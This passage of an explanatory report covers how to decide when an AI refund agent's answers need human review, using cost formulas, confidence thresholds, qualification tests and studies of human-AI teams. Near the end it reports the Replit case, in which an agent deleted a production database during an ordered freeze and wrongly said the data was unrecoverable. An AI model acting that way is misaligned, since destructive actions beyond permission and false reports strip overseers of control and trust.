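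Under the current process, staff may also need two days to issue a refund in a normal week and two weeks after a storm, and customers who wait tend to call again. If the company postpones the launch to keep testing, it also forgoes any savings from the agent during that time.

### When an answer is worth checking

Take a single request that the agent has finished. The company can accept the answer or have a person review it. Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is wrong, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and q the probability that the answer is still wrong after the review. Accepting costs pL on average and reviewing costs c + qL, so accepting is cheaper when

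pL < c + qL, or p < c/L + q

If a review costs €4, an error costs €60 and reviewers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the company should accept an AI answer without review when its chance of being wrong is below 4/60 + 0.05, or 11.7 per cent. Some of these answers are more likely to be wrong than a reviewer's, but checking them would cost more than it saves.

The limit depends on the cost of an error. It rises to 25 per cent if an error costs €20 and falls to 5.8 per cent if one costs €500. It never falls below q, however large L becomes, because on cost alone there is no point in sending a case to a reviewer who is more likely to get it wrong than the agent.

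c should include the cost of delay. If a reviewed request waits two days and this leads to an average of €1.50 in extra phone calls, c is €5.50 and the limit rises to 14.2 per cent.

The formula's weakest assumption is that q, the reviewer's error rate, stays the same whatever the agent proposes. If a reviewer approves every draft, q equals the agent's error rate, p, and the review costs €4 without correcting anything.

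### Estimating the error probability

The company can't observe p for a new request. It has only the agent's confidence score, and it has to find out from past cases which error rate goes with which score. The results might look like this for an agent that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases overall:

| Confidence score | Share of requests | Agent's error rate | Cost of accepting (p × €60) | Cost of reviewing (€4 + 0.05 × €60) |
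|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 40% | 1% | €0.60 | €7.00 |
| 90–94 | 20% | 4% | €2.40 | €7.00 |
| 85–89 | 10% | 9% | €5.40 | €7.00 |
| 70–84 | 15% | 16% | €9.60 | €7.00 |
| Below 70 | 15% | 37% | €22.20 | €7.00 |

The company should accept answers with a score of 85 or more, which cover 70 per cent of requests and are right 97 per cent of the time. It should not set the threshold by the average error rate of the accepted answers. Accepting the 70–84 band as well would bring that average to 5.3 per cent, well below the limit of 11.7 per cent, but the company would lose €2.60 on every request in that band.

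In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Chatrath and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. With a useful confidence score, raising the threshold for answering lowers both.

The score only has to put cases in roughly the right order, since the company measures the error rates itself. Agents' own estimates of their success are often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22 per cent of tasks predicted a success rate of 77 per cent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such scores help to rank cases but need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities.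 The problem is harder when work takes several steps, and Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point to errors that compound from step to step and to uncertainty from external tools.

The timing of the agent's estimate may matter too. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. If this held for refunds, the company could escalate some requests before the agent touched a booking, but reviewers would then have no draft to start from.

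Unlike selective prediction, learning to defer also considers how well people handle each kind of case. Suppose the agent is wrong on 12 per cent of bereavement claims and 12 per cent of tickets paid for with points. Reviewers are wrong on 2 per cent of the bereavement claims but 15 per cent of the points tickets, which involve a long conversion table. The limits are then 8.7 and 21.7 per cent, so the bereavement claims should go to staff and the points tickets to the agent. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat both alike. To use learning to defer, the company needs records of how often its reviewers are wrong on each kind of request, and it must update them when the rules or the staff change.

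### A month of refunds

With the threshold at 85, reviewers receive 30 per cent of requests. They resolve 95 per cent of these correctly, slightly less than the 97 per cent that staff achieve on all requests, because the escalated ones are harder. The reliability of the whole system is

0.70 × 97% + 0.30 × 95% = 96.4%

The agent costs €0.20 per request. A member of staff who handles a request from the beginning costs €6, compared with €4 for reviewing a draft. For each option, the cost per request includes the cost of errors:

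| Option | Reliability | Errors in 10,000 requests | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 97% | 300 | 6.00 + 0.03 × 60 = €7.80 |
| Full automation | 90% | 1,000 | 0.20 + 0.10 × 60 = €6.20 |
| Automation with escalation | 96.4% | 360 | 0.20 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.036 × 60 = €3.56 |

Full automation is cheaper than people alone even though it causes more than three times as many errors. This result depends heavily on L, the estimated cost of an error, because people alone would be cheaper if L were more than about €83. Escalation would remain cheaper than people alone until L reached about €770.

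Automation with escalation saves €4.24 per request compared with people alone, so postponing the launch by a month would cost the company €42,400. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its test was misleading and that only 80 per cent of the accepted answers are right. In that case, the system would cost €10.70 per request, €2.90 more than staff. If the company needed three months to notice, it would lose €87,000, so the expected loss is €8,700. Another month of testing would cost far more than it could save, even if it were certain to reveal the problem. More testing would be worthwhile if the company might not notice for two years, or if some errors could do damage that money can't repair.

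Now a new refund rule takes effect, but nobody updates the agent. The accuracy of its accepted answers falls from 97 to 88 per cent, but its confidence stays as high as before, so it still escalates 30 per cent of requests. Reviewers know the new rule and still resolve 95 per cent of those. Reliability falls to 90.1 per cent, errors rise from 360 to 990 a month, and the cost per request rises to €7.34. People alone are cheaper if accepted accuracy falls below about 86.9 per cent.

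Reviewing every request is a better fallback than returning all the work to people. At 88 per cent accuracy, the accepted answers are wrong slightly more often than the 11.7 per cent limit allows, so reviewing every request would already be worth the cost. It would cost €7.20 per request, provided that reviewers could check 10,000 requests a month instead of 3,000 and remain as accurate. But the company would first have to detect the problem, which would not have changed the agent's confidence or the number of escalations.

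With 30 per cent of requests under review, these figures also give a minimum total reliability of 89.3 per cent, above which escalation costs less than people alone. A company that set its target at this minimum would accept 1,067 errors a month instead of today's 300, and L would not include some of the harm to customers. Many companies would therefore want a stricter target. If the travel company required the system with escalation to match its staff's 97 per cent reliability, the system would fall short at 96.4 per cent, even though it costs less than half as much as people alone.

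### From a target to a test

If the company sets a target of 95 per cent, an estimate of 96.4 per cent from a few hundred cases doesn't establish that the system meets it, since the estimate may be above the system's true rate by chance. Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI designed a procedure, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), to deal with this uncertainty.

After defining success, testers run the agent on a sample of cases and save each answer with its confidence score. They divide the cases into a development half and a held-out half. On the development half, they try different thresholds and choose the one that meets the target with the least human review. This takes no further runs, because the agent has finished its work before anyone decides whether to review it. If s is the share of accepted cases, a their accuracy and h the reviewers' success rate, the reliability at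 each threshold is

R = s·a + (1 − s)·h

READY minimises the cost of the agent and its reviewers for a given reliability. It doesn't account for the cost of errors, so an organisation has to set its own reliability target.

The testers then freeze the threshold and apply it to the held-out cases. They calculate a lower confidence bound, chosen so that if the true figure were below it, the chance of a sample this good would be at most 5 per cent. The system qualifies only if this bound reaches the target. If it fails, the testers must not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

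Chatrath and colleagues' results for Sonnet 5 on the clinical audits show how this works. The target was 76 per cent. Of 375 held-out audits, the frozen threshold sent 111 to review and accepted 264, of which 221 were right (these counts follow from the published percentages). The study assumed that reviewers resolve 90 per cent of their cases, so estimated reliability was

221/375 + (111/375) × 90% ≈ 85.6%

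Of the accepted answers, 83.7 per cent were right, with a lower bound of about 79.5 per cent. Using the lower figure reduces total reliability to 82.6 per cent, which is still above the target. Testers also calculate the break-even reviewer quality, which is the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify. For Sonnet 5 it was 67.7 per cent, and an organisation can check whether its own reviewers meet that rate.

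GLM-5.2 failed the test with a lower bound of 72.5 per cent, even though its estimate of 76.2 per cent was just above the target. It sent only 10.9 per cent of audits to review, so even perfect reviewers would have raised the bound to no more than about 73.6 per cent.

A threshold can meet the target on the development half by luck, so the study required a margin of 5 percentage points above the target there. It tried 31 targets on each of the 16 systems. With the margin, 95 per cent of the resulting policies qualified on the held-out cases, compared with 46 per cent without it. A threshold that only just meets the target during development is therefore unreliable on new cases.

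The travel company would need a larger sample than many people expect. Suppose it tests the agent on 400 held-out requests, and the agent finishes 280 and gets 272 of those right. If reviewers handle the rest with 95 per cent accuracy, the estimated overall accuracy is 96.5 per cent, but the lower bound is about 94.9 per cent, just short of the target. If the proportions were the same in 1,000 requests, the lower bound would be about 95.6 per cent and the system would qualify. Running each of the 400 requests five times wouldn't help much, because the sample would still contain only 400 different requests.

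### How far the READY results carry

No reviewers took part in the clinical-audit study. The 90 per cent success rate is an assumption, and the difference in review between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, which had nearly the same accuracy, depends heavily on it. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 76 per cent target with other values:

| Assumed reviewer success | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Difference in points |
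|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 27.2 |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 20.3 |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 9.6 |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 1.6 |

Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row, which supports the claim that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a system. But budgeting for reviewers requires measuring how good they are. A single success rate for reviewers may also be too simple, because they probably do worse on cases that are hard for the agent.

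The definition of success matters as much. In 21.9 per cent of all runs, the agent made a procedural mistake serious enough to disqualify the audit, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. Counting those runs as failures raised the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, from 53.0 to 69.8 per cent. At the 76 per cent target, the share rose from about 38 to 100 per cent for two of Google's Gemini Flash systems.

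A target of 76 per cent is low. If reviewers resolve 90 per cent of cases, people alone would presumably do much better, so an organisation that adopted the target would be accepting worse work in return for lower costs. Raising the target to 85 per cent removed most of the saving, because every system then needed review of more than 90 per cent of audits. The study is therefore better evidence for the method than for handing clinical audits over to AI.

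Some systems also gave confidence scores too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values. It technically qualified, but only if people reviewed all of its work, because no other threshold met the 76 per cent target with its margin.

A simple business rule did about as well as confidence at selecting cases for human review. Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applied the confidence threshold only to the others. It required review of 48.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 53.0 per cent for the threshold alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were wrong more often, so the type of answer helped predict errors. The travel company should try the same with its ticket types before it relies on confidence alone.

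Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they need this kind of test. But the formulas are simple enough for a company to apply without Scale AI, and the study reports results unfavorable to its own approach, such as the comparison with the business rule. The study covers only one workflow, though, and its held-out cases come from the same population as the development cases. Chatrath and colleagues state that a qualification doesn't guarantee the same reliability after the work changes.

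A company that tests many systems is more likely to approve an unsuitable one, because each unsuitable system has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing. If 16 systems were all just below the target and the tests were independent, there would be about a 56 per cent chance of at least one passing. The company can reduce this risk by testing the system it chooses once more on fresh cases.

### Rare and severe errors

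Average reliability counts a refund that is €10 too low the same as a €20,000 payment to a fraudster. Severe errors need a separate limit, and a test of a few hundred cases provides very little information about them.

Suppose the company tests 300 requests and finds no severe error. If the true rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for r gives about 1 per cent. In general, after n cases without a failure, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is approximately

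r ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 300 cases without a failure is thus compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent, or 100 severe errors a month at the travel company. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is three months of requests. A single failure in 300 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent.

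If a severe error costs €20,000 and staff never make one, then one severe error in every 4,700 requests would cancel the saving of €4.24 per request. The company would need about 14,000 cases without a severe error to exclude that rate. It's much easier to make the error impossible. If the payment tool rejects any amount above €500, the company has to test that limit, but it doesn't have to estimate how often the agent would try to pay €20,000.

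The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as future work, so it doesn't apply to a test drawn from a single quiet season or one made up of cases chosen because they are difficult.

READY allows such a limit as an optional extra condition. An organisation can cap the probability of a named event, such as paying the wrong person, or cap the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases (conditional value at risk). A sample of 375 cases would include only about four in that worst 1 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues advise reporting insufficient evidence in that situation instead of relaxing the limit.

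### Confidence scores after a change

All these calculations rely on the confidence score still separating good answers from bad ones. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a system for sorting support tickets would. They used held-out cases to set thresholds so that, with 90 per cent confidence, no more than 10 per cent of accepted answers would be wrong. They then applied the thresholds to nine kinds of changed data, such as new subjects or an extra, nearly identical option. With three training runs each, this made 27 tests per model.

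For the smaller model, a threshold on the probability of its chosen answer let errors exceed the 10 per cent limit in 15 of the 27 tests. A score that also used the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options did so in 5. For the larger model, errors exceeded the limit in 5 tests with the first method and 3 with the second. The second method kept errors within the limit in most tests, but only by accepting an average of 38 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 56 per cent for the larger.

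A stricter limit of 5 per cent was hard to certify. When the team used only unchanged cases to set the threshold, most runs had no threshold that passed, so the models accepted almost nothing. The samples were too small, as in the travel company's test of 400 requests.

After some changes, no confidence threshold was safe. On two of the new subjects, customers' banking questions and financial news, 30 to 60 per cent of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the most confident 5 per cent. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong, but their full system still accepted about 60 per cent of the answers. An agent given only the voucher rule is in a similar position when the right outcome is cash.

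Image models can fail in the same way. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated clouds to satellite pictures and used confidence to decide which classifications to accept. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15 per cent, yet the confidence rule still accepted nearly every case. Two standard corrections for overconfidence couldn't fix this. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also reports that abstaining became less effective at removing errors as the data changed more.

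However, thresholds don't always fail. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one benchmark of long factual answers kept errors broadly near the target on another. The two benchmarks have similar tasks, so this was probably a smaller change than a new subject or a new rule.

A more basic problem with the confidence score is that it can't account for a new rule nobody has told the agent about. A cancellation request in March can look exactly like one in February, so the agent will report the same confidence even though the right answer has changed. Calculating confidence differently from the same input can't fix this. The operating envelope can help if someone records the new policy version there, because the software will then escalate every request until the company has updated and retested the agent.

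When a change shows in the input, the company can include altered or unfamiliar cases when it sets the threshold. Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on ordinary cases and another on two unfamiliar datasets, then applied the stricter threshold everywhere. With their full score, this reduced the number of tests over the 10 per cent limit from 4 to 3 for the smaller model and from 6 to 2 for the larger, but the larger model's coverage fell from 60.1 to 52.7 per cent. The team noticed this rule only after analysing the results and says others still need to confirm it.

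The monthly example leaves out the cost of upkeep. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of maintaining a credit-risk model on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They counted 5 points for retraining the model and 1 point for recalibrating its scores, so retraining every year for nine years came to 45 points. Intervening only when changes in the data passed set thresholds cut this total by about 73 per cent, but made the model modestly worse at ranking borrowers. The reduction is probably optimistic, because they chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they measured it. If a full retest cost the travel company €5,000, doing one every month would add €0.50 to each request and reduce the saving per request from €4.24 to €3.74.

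## Which decisions should stay with people?

The cost rule for escalation treats a member of staff as a reviewer with a known price and error rate. It doesn't explain why a person would do better than the agent on a given request, or whether some decisions should stay with people even when people do no better. Organisations usually give five reasons for keeping a decision with a person: the person knows something the system doesn't, the case is outside the operating envelope, the action can't be undone, the decision depends on contested values, or someone has to answer for it. Experiments can test whether people do better because of their extra knowledge or on cases outside the operating envelope. Contested values and the need for someone to answer for the decision would still matter if the agent never made a mistake.

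### The broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about this long before AI agents existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared experts' judgment of the facts (clinical prediction) with formulas based on past cases (statistical prediction) as ways to predict outcomes such as students' grades or whether a parolee will reoffend. He found about 20 studies comparing the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

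Meehl also gave the best-known argument for expert judgment. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they also had interview information.

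These results don't refute the broken-leg argument, because an expert who sees the formula's prediction could follow it except in cases like the broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) replied in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that in the few studies that let experts overrule a formula, the experts would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. The experts saw too many exceptions, and few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg, where nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that it will keep the person from going to the cinema.

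Even a good judge can do harm by overruling an accurate system. Suppose the travel company's agent settles 7,000 requests a month without escalation, and 97 per cent of its answers are right. A supervisor skims the answers and reverses any that look wrong. She reverses 60 per cent of the wrong answers and only 5 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 126 of the 210 errors but spoils about 340 correct answers, so errors double to about 420.

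In general, let a be the agent's accuracy, u the share of wrong answers she objects to and v the share of right answers she objects to. If every reversal of a wrong answer produces the right one, her reversals reduce errors only when

(1 − a)·u > a·v, or u/v > a/(1 − a)

At 97 per cent accuracy, u/v has to be above 32, and hers is 12.

The supervisor's objections are still useful if they lead to a proper review instead of a reversal. She objects to about 466 answers a month, and reviewing them at €4 each costs about €1,900. If reviewers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviews remove about 100 errors, which saves about €6,200 at €60 each. The cost of the supervisor's own time would have to be subtracted from the difference of about €4,300.

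The old studies may not fully apply to language models. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. Experts' answers vary from day to day, and the Princeton tests of repeated tasks showed that agents' answers vary too.

The travel company can check whether its clerks have special knowledge by asking what they would look at that the AI agent can't. A clerk who reads only the same message and booking record has no extra facts to add, but one who can phone the airline may learn something relevant. If the missing fact comes up often, it's usually better to record it and give it to the agent.

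### When conditions change

The case for leaving decisions with people is stronger when the work changes, provided that their judgement stays as good. In the earlier example of a refund rule that nobody passed on to the agent, the accuracy of its accepted answers falls to 88 per cent. If the supervisor still objects to 60 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, her ratio is still 12, which is now well above the 7.3 she needs to correct more errors than she introduces. Her reversals did harm in February, but in March they cut the errors from 840 to about 640.

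But people's experience also comes from the old conditions. A clerk who has issued vouchers for six years may keep issuing them after 1 March, and would then object to the agent's correct answers. In a 2021 experiment, Liu, Lai and Tan tested teams of people and AI on cases unlike those the AI had learned from. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, reports that the teams did no better than the AI alone on these cases, where one would expect people to help most.

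There are other reasons to give unfamiliar cases to staff. When an airline goes bankrupt, a clerk can phone the administrator, ask a lawyer or put the request aside for a week. An agent might do these things too, but nobody has tested whether it does them sensibly. A clerk's mistake also tends to affect fewer customers than the agent's. So the company can reasonably send cases outside the envelope to people even without evidence that people are good at them. It should give them time to investigate, since a clerk who has to decide within two minutes loses most of this advantage.

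### Combining people and AI

Most organisations would like to have both, with an AI system that proposes an answer and a person who decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each of 370 results as Hedges' g, a difference in average performance relative to the spread of the scores:

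g = J · (mean of the combination − mean of the comparison) / s

Here s is the standard deviation and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But compared with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, they did worse, with an average g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The comparison with the better of the two varied with the kind of work and with who was stronger:

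| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative work could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant.

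In one set of experiments, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

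The comparison is severe because an experimenter knows afterwards who did better, and chance slightly inflates the higher of two measured scores. An organisation that can't automate fully, perhaps for legal reasons, cares more about the gain over people alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* reports no clear overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

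A larger analysis of newer systems found much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combinations did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

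The new analysis gives less support to the encouraging result for skilled people, because people working with AI did much better than people alone only where the AI was stronger. AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading for this review. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model's choices matched 83 per cent of the decisions on which papers to include. Peer review takes time, so many of the systems tested are probably well behind the best current models.

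Medical trials show that giving doctors the final say can lower performance. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, tested a system in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians using the system scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used it wasn't statistically significant.

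People can add something the AI lacks if neither is allowed to overrule the other. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups did better than a physician alone, a model alone, or groups of only physicians or only models. The travel company could use this approach for difficult requests. A clerk and the agent would each reach an answer without seeing the other's, and a second clerk would look at the file if the answers differed. This costs more than reviewing a draft, so it only makes sense where errors are expensive.

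People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical experiment had 30 trials in one session, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Combinations did somewhat better with such feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (−0.17), though the evidence for a difference is tentative. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study deliberately varied feedback, so something else about these experiments may explain the difference. It would still cost the travel company little to tell its clerks what became of the requests they decided, so this is probably worth doing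 whatever the exact effect.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The evidence is therefore mainly against having staff approve every answer from an agent that outperforms them. It is less relevant to escalation, in which the agent handles some requests and people handle others. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for how many they tested, and they regard the finding as a lead for further experiments.

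### Dividing a decision into stages

A decision involves several kinds of work, so asking who decides is too coarse for most workflows. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice, each of which can have its own level of automation. Its scale for choosing and acting has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the person. In between, the computer may suggest one option, carry it out if the person approves, allow a limited time for a veto, or act first and report afterwards.

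For the travel company's agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Ordinary refund of €80 | Request for an exception after a death in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Agent reads the message and finds the booking and the rule | The same |
| Analyse | Agent works out what the customer is owed | Agent works out what the written rule allows |
| Choose | Agent decides | Clerk decides, with no recommendation from the agent |
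| Act | Agent pays and records the payment | Payment tool pays the amount the clerk enters |

The company saves clerical time on both requests, even though a person makes the second decision. In their air traffic control example, Parasuraman and colleagues favoured a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information if it proved reliable. They accepted a high level for choosing what to do only where the risk was low. Where the risk was higher, they thought the computer should at most suggest an option and leave the controller to act.

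Automating the early stages can still determine the outcome, even when a person makes the final decision. If a renamed field causes the agent to wrongly summarize a ticket as non-refundable, a clerk who relies on the summary will refuse the refund, and the company will record the refusal as a human decision. The clerk needs access to the original booking and should have to open it before refusing a large claim.

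### An AI score that allocates attention

The MASAI trial in Sweden automated a different choice, which was how much human attention each case should get. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software could also mark suspicious areas. They were told to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.

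| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group and took 44 per cent fewer readings. More detection isn't necessarily better, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

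The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, so it passed narrowly. The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval afterwards. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have found at a later stage, and some may have been harmless. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without.

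Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman. They were told to recall everyone in the group with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms low. When the software failed to analyse an examination, which happened 342 times, the process defaulted to standard double reading.

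The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, and it isn't evidence for removing the last reader. It also tested only one version of the software with one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women. The manufacturer had set the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2 per cent got a 10. A hospital with other machines or patients could have a different share of 10s and would have to plan its staffing accordingly. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

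### Actions that cannot be undone

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software. By his account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent then deleted the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing any code. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as an example of an agent that seemed capable in internal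 assessments but failed in use.

Lemkin had decided that nothing should change, so the decision nominally stayed with a person. But the agent still had permission to delete the database, and its only restriction was an instruction. An instruction is one more input to a language model, which may or may not act on it. The database enforces permissions by rejecting a delete command from any account that isn't allowed to delete. In MASAI, the software could not recall or dismiss a woman, whatever score it produced. A company that reserves an action for people should therefore remove the agent's access to it, or have the tool require an approval that only a person can give.

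Other safeguards may do more than a person's approval, which doesn't make an action reversible. A deletion does little harm if there is a backup that someone has tested by restoring it. A delay of an hour gives the customer time to notice a mistake. At the travel company, a wrong payment is annoying but often recoverable. Cancelling a seat on a full flight is worse, because the airline may resell it within minutes. It makes sense for a clerk to confirm those cancellations and leave the small payments to the agent.

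Waiting for a person can also cause irreversible harm. During a strike, the last seats on other airlines may sell out while a rebooking request waits for a clerk. For those requests, the company might let the agent reserve a seat immediately and have a clerk confirm the purchase before the reservation expires.

### Contested values and answerability

Suppose a customer wants a refund because her grandmother's partner of thirty years has died, and the policy covers "immediate family". Two clerks can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to pay. The comparisons between experts and formulas depended on a later outcome, such as a grade or a new offence, that showed which was right. No later event will show which clerk is right, so a high accuracy score is little help in choosing whether a person or an AI should decide.

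If each clerk followed their own conscience, whether a customer got paid would depend on who opened the file. Managers should instead settle the general question once, write down the answer and let the agent apply it. People still choose the rule and handle cases of hardship that managers didn't foresee when they wrote it. If clerks keep making the same exception, the rule probably needs to change.

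The need to hold someone responsible is a weaker reason than it seems for having a person decide each case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, although no employee had made the mistake. A company still needs someone who can explain a decision, correct it and stop the AI agent if necessary, but that person doesn't have to approve every refund.

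Some laws require a person to be involved in individual cases. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. It is debatable whether refusing an €80 refund is significant enough, but giving customers a simple way to reach a clerk would be sensible anyway. Customers who are wrongly refused could then complain, though those who get too much money may not report it.

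Making a named person responsible for a decision can also be unfair. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A clerk who approves 400 drafts a day is in that position. Overtrust and loss of skill make the problem worse, so an approval is only useful if the clerk has the time, information and authority to refuse.

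### An allocation for the travel company

These reasons lead to a different answer for each kind of decision:

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rules, and the reliability target | Managers | Contested values, answerability |
| Refund inside the envelope with a confidence score of 85 or more | Agent | It is about as accurate as staff and much cheaper |
| Refund inside the envelope with a lower score | Clerk, who sees the agent's draft | A review costs less than the likely errors |
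| Anything outside the envelope | Clerk, with documents gathered by the agent | Nobody has tested the agent on it |
| Bereavement, illness and other requests for an exception | Clerk, without a recommendation | Contested values, facts missing from the record |
| Cancelling a seat on a full flight | Agent prepares it and a clerk confirms | The customer may lose the seat for good |
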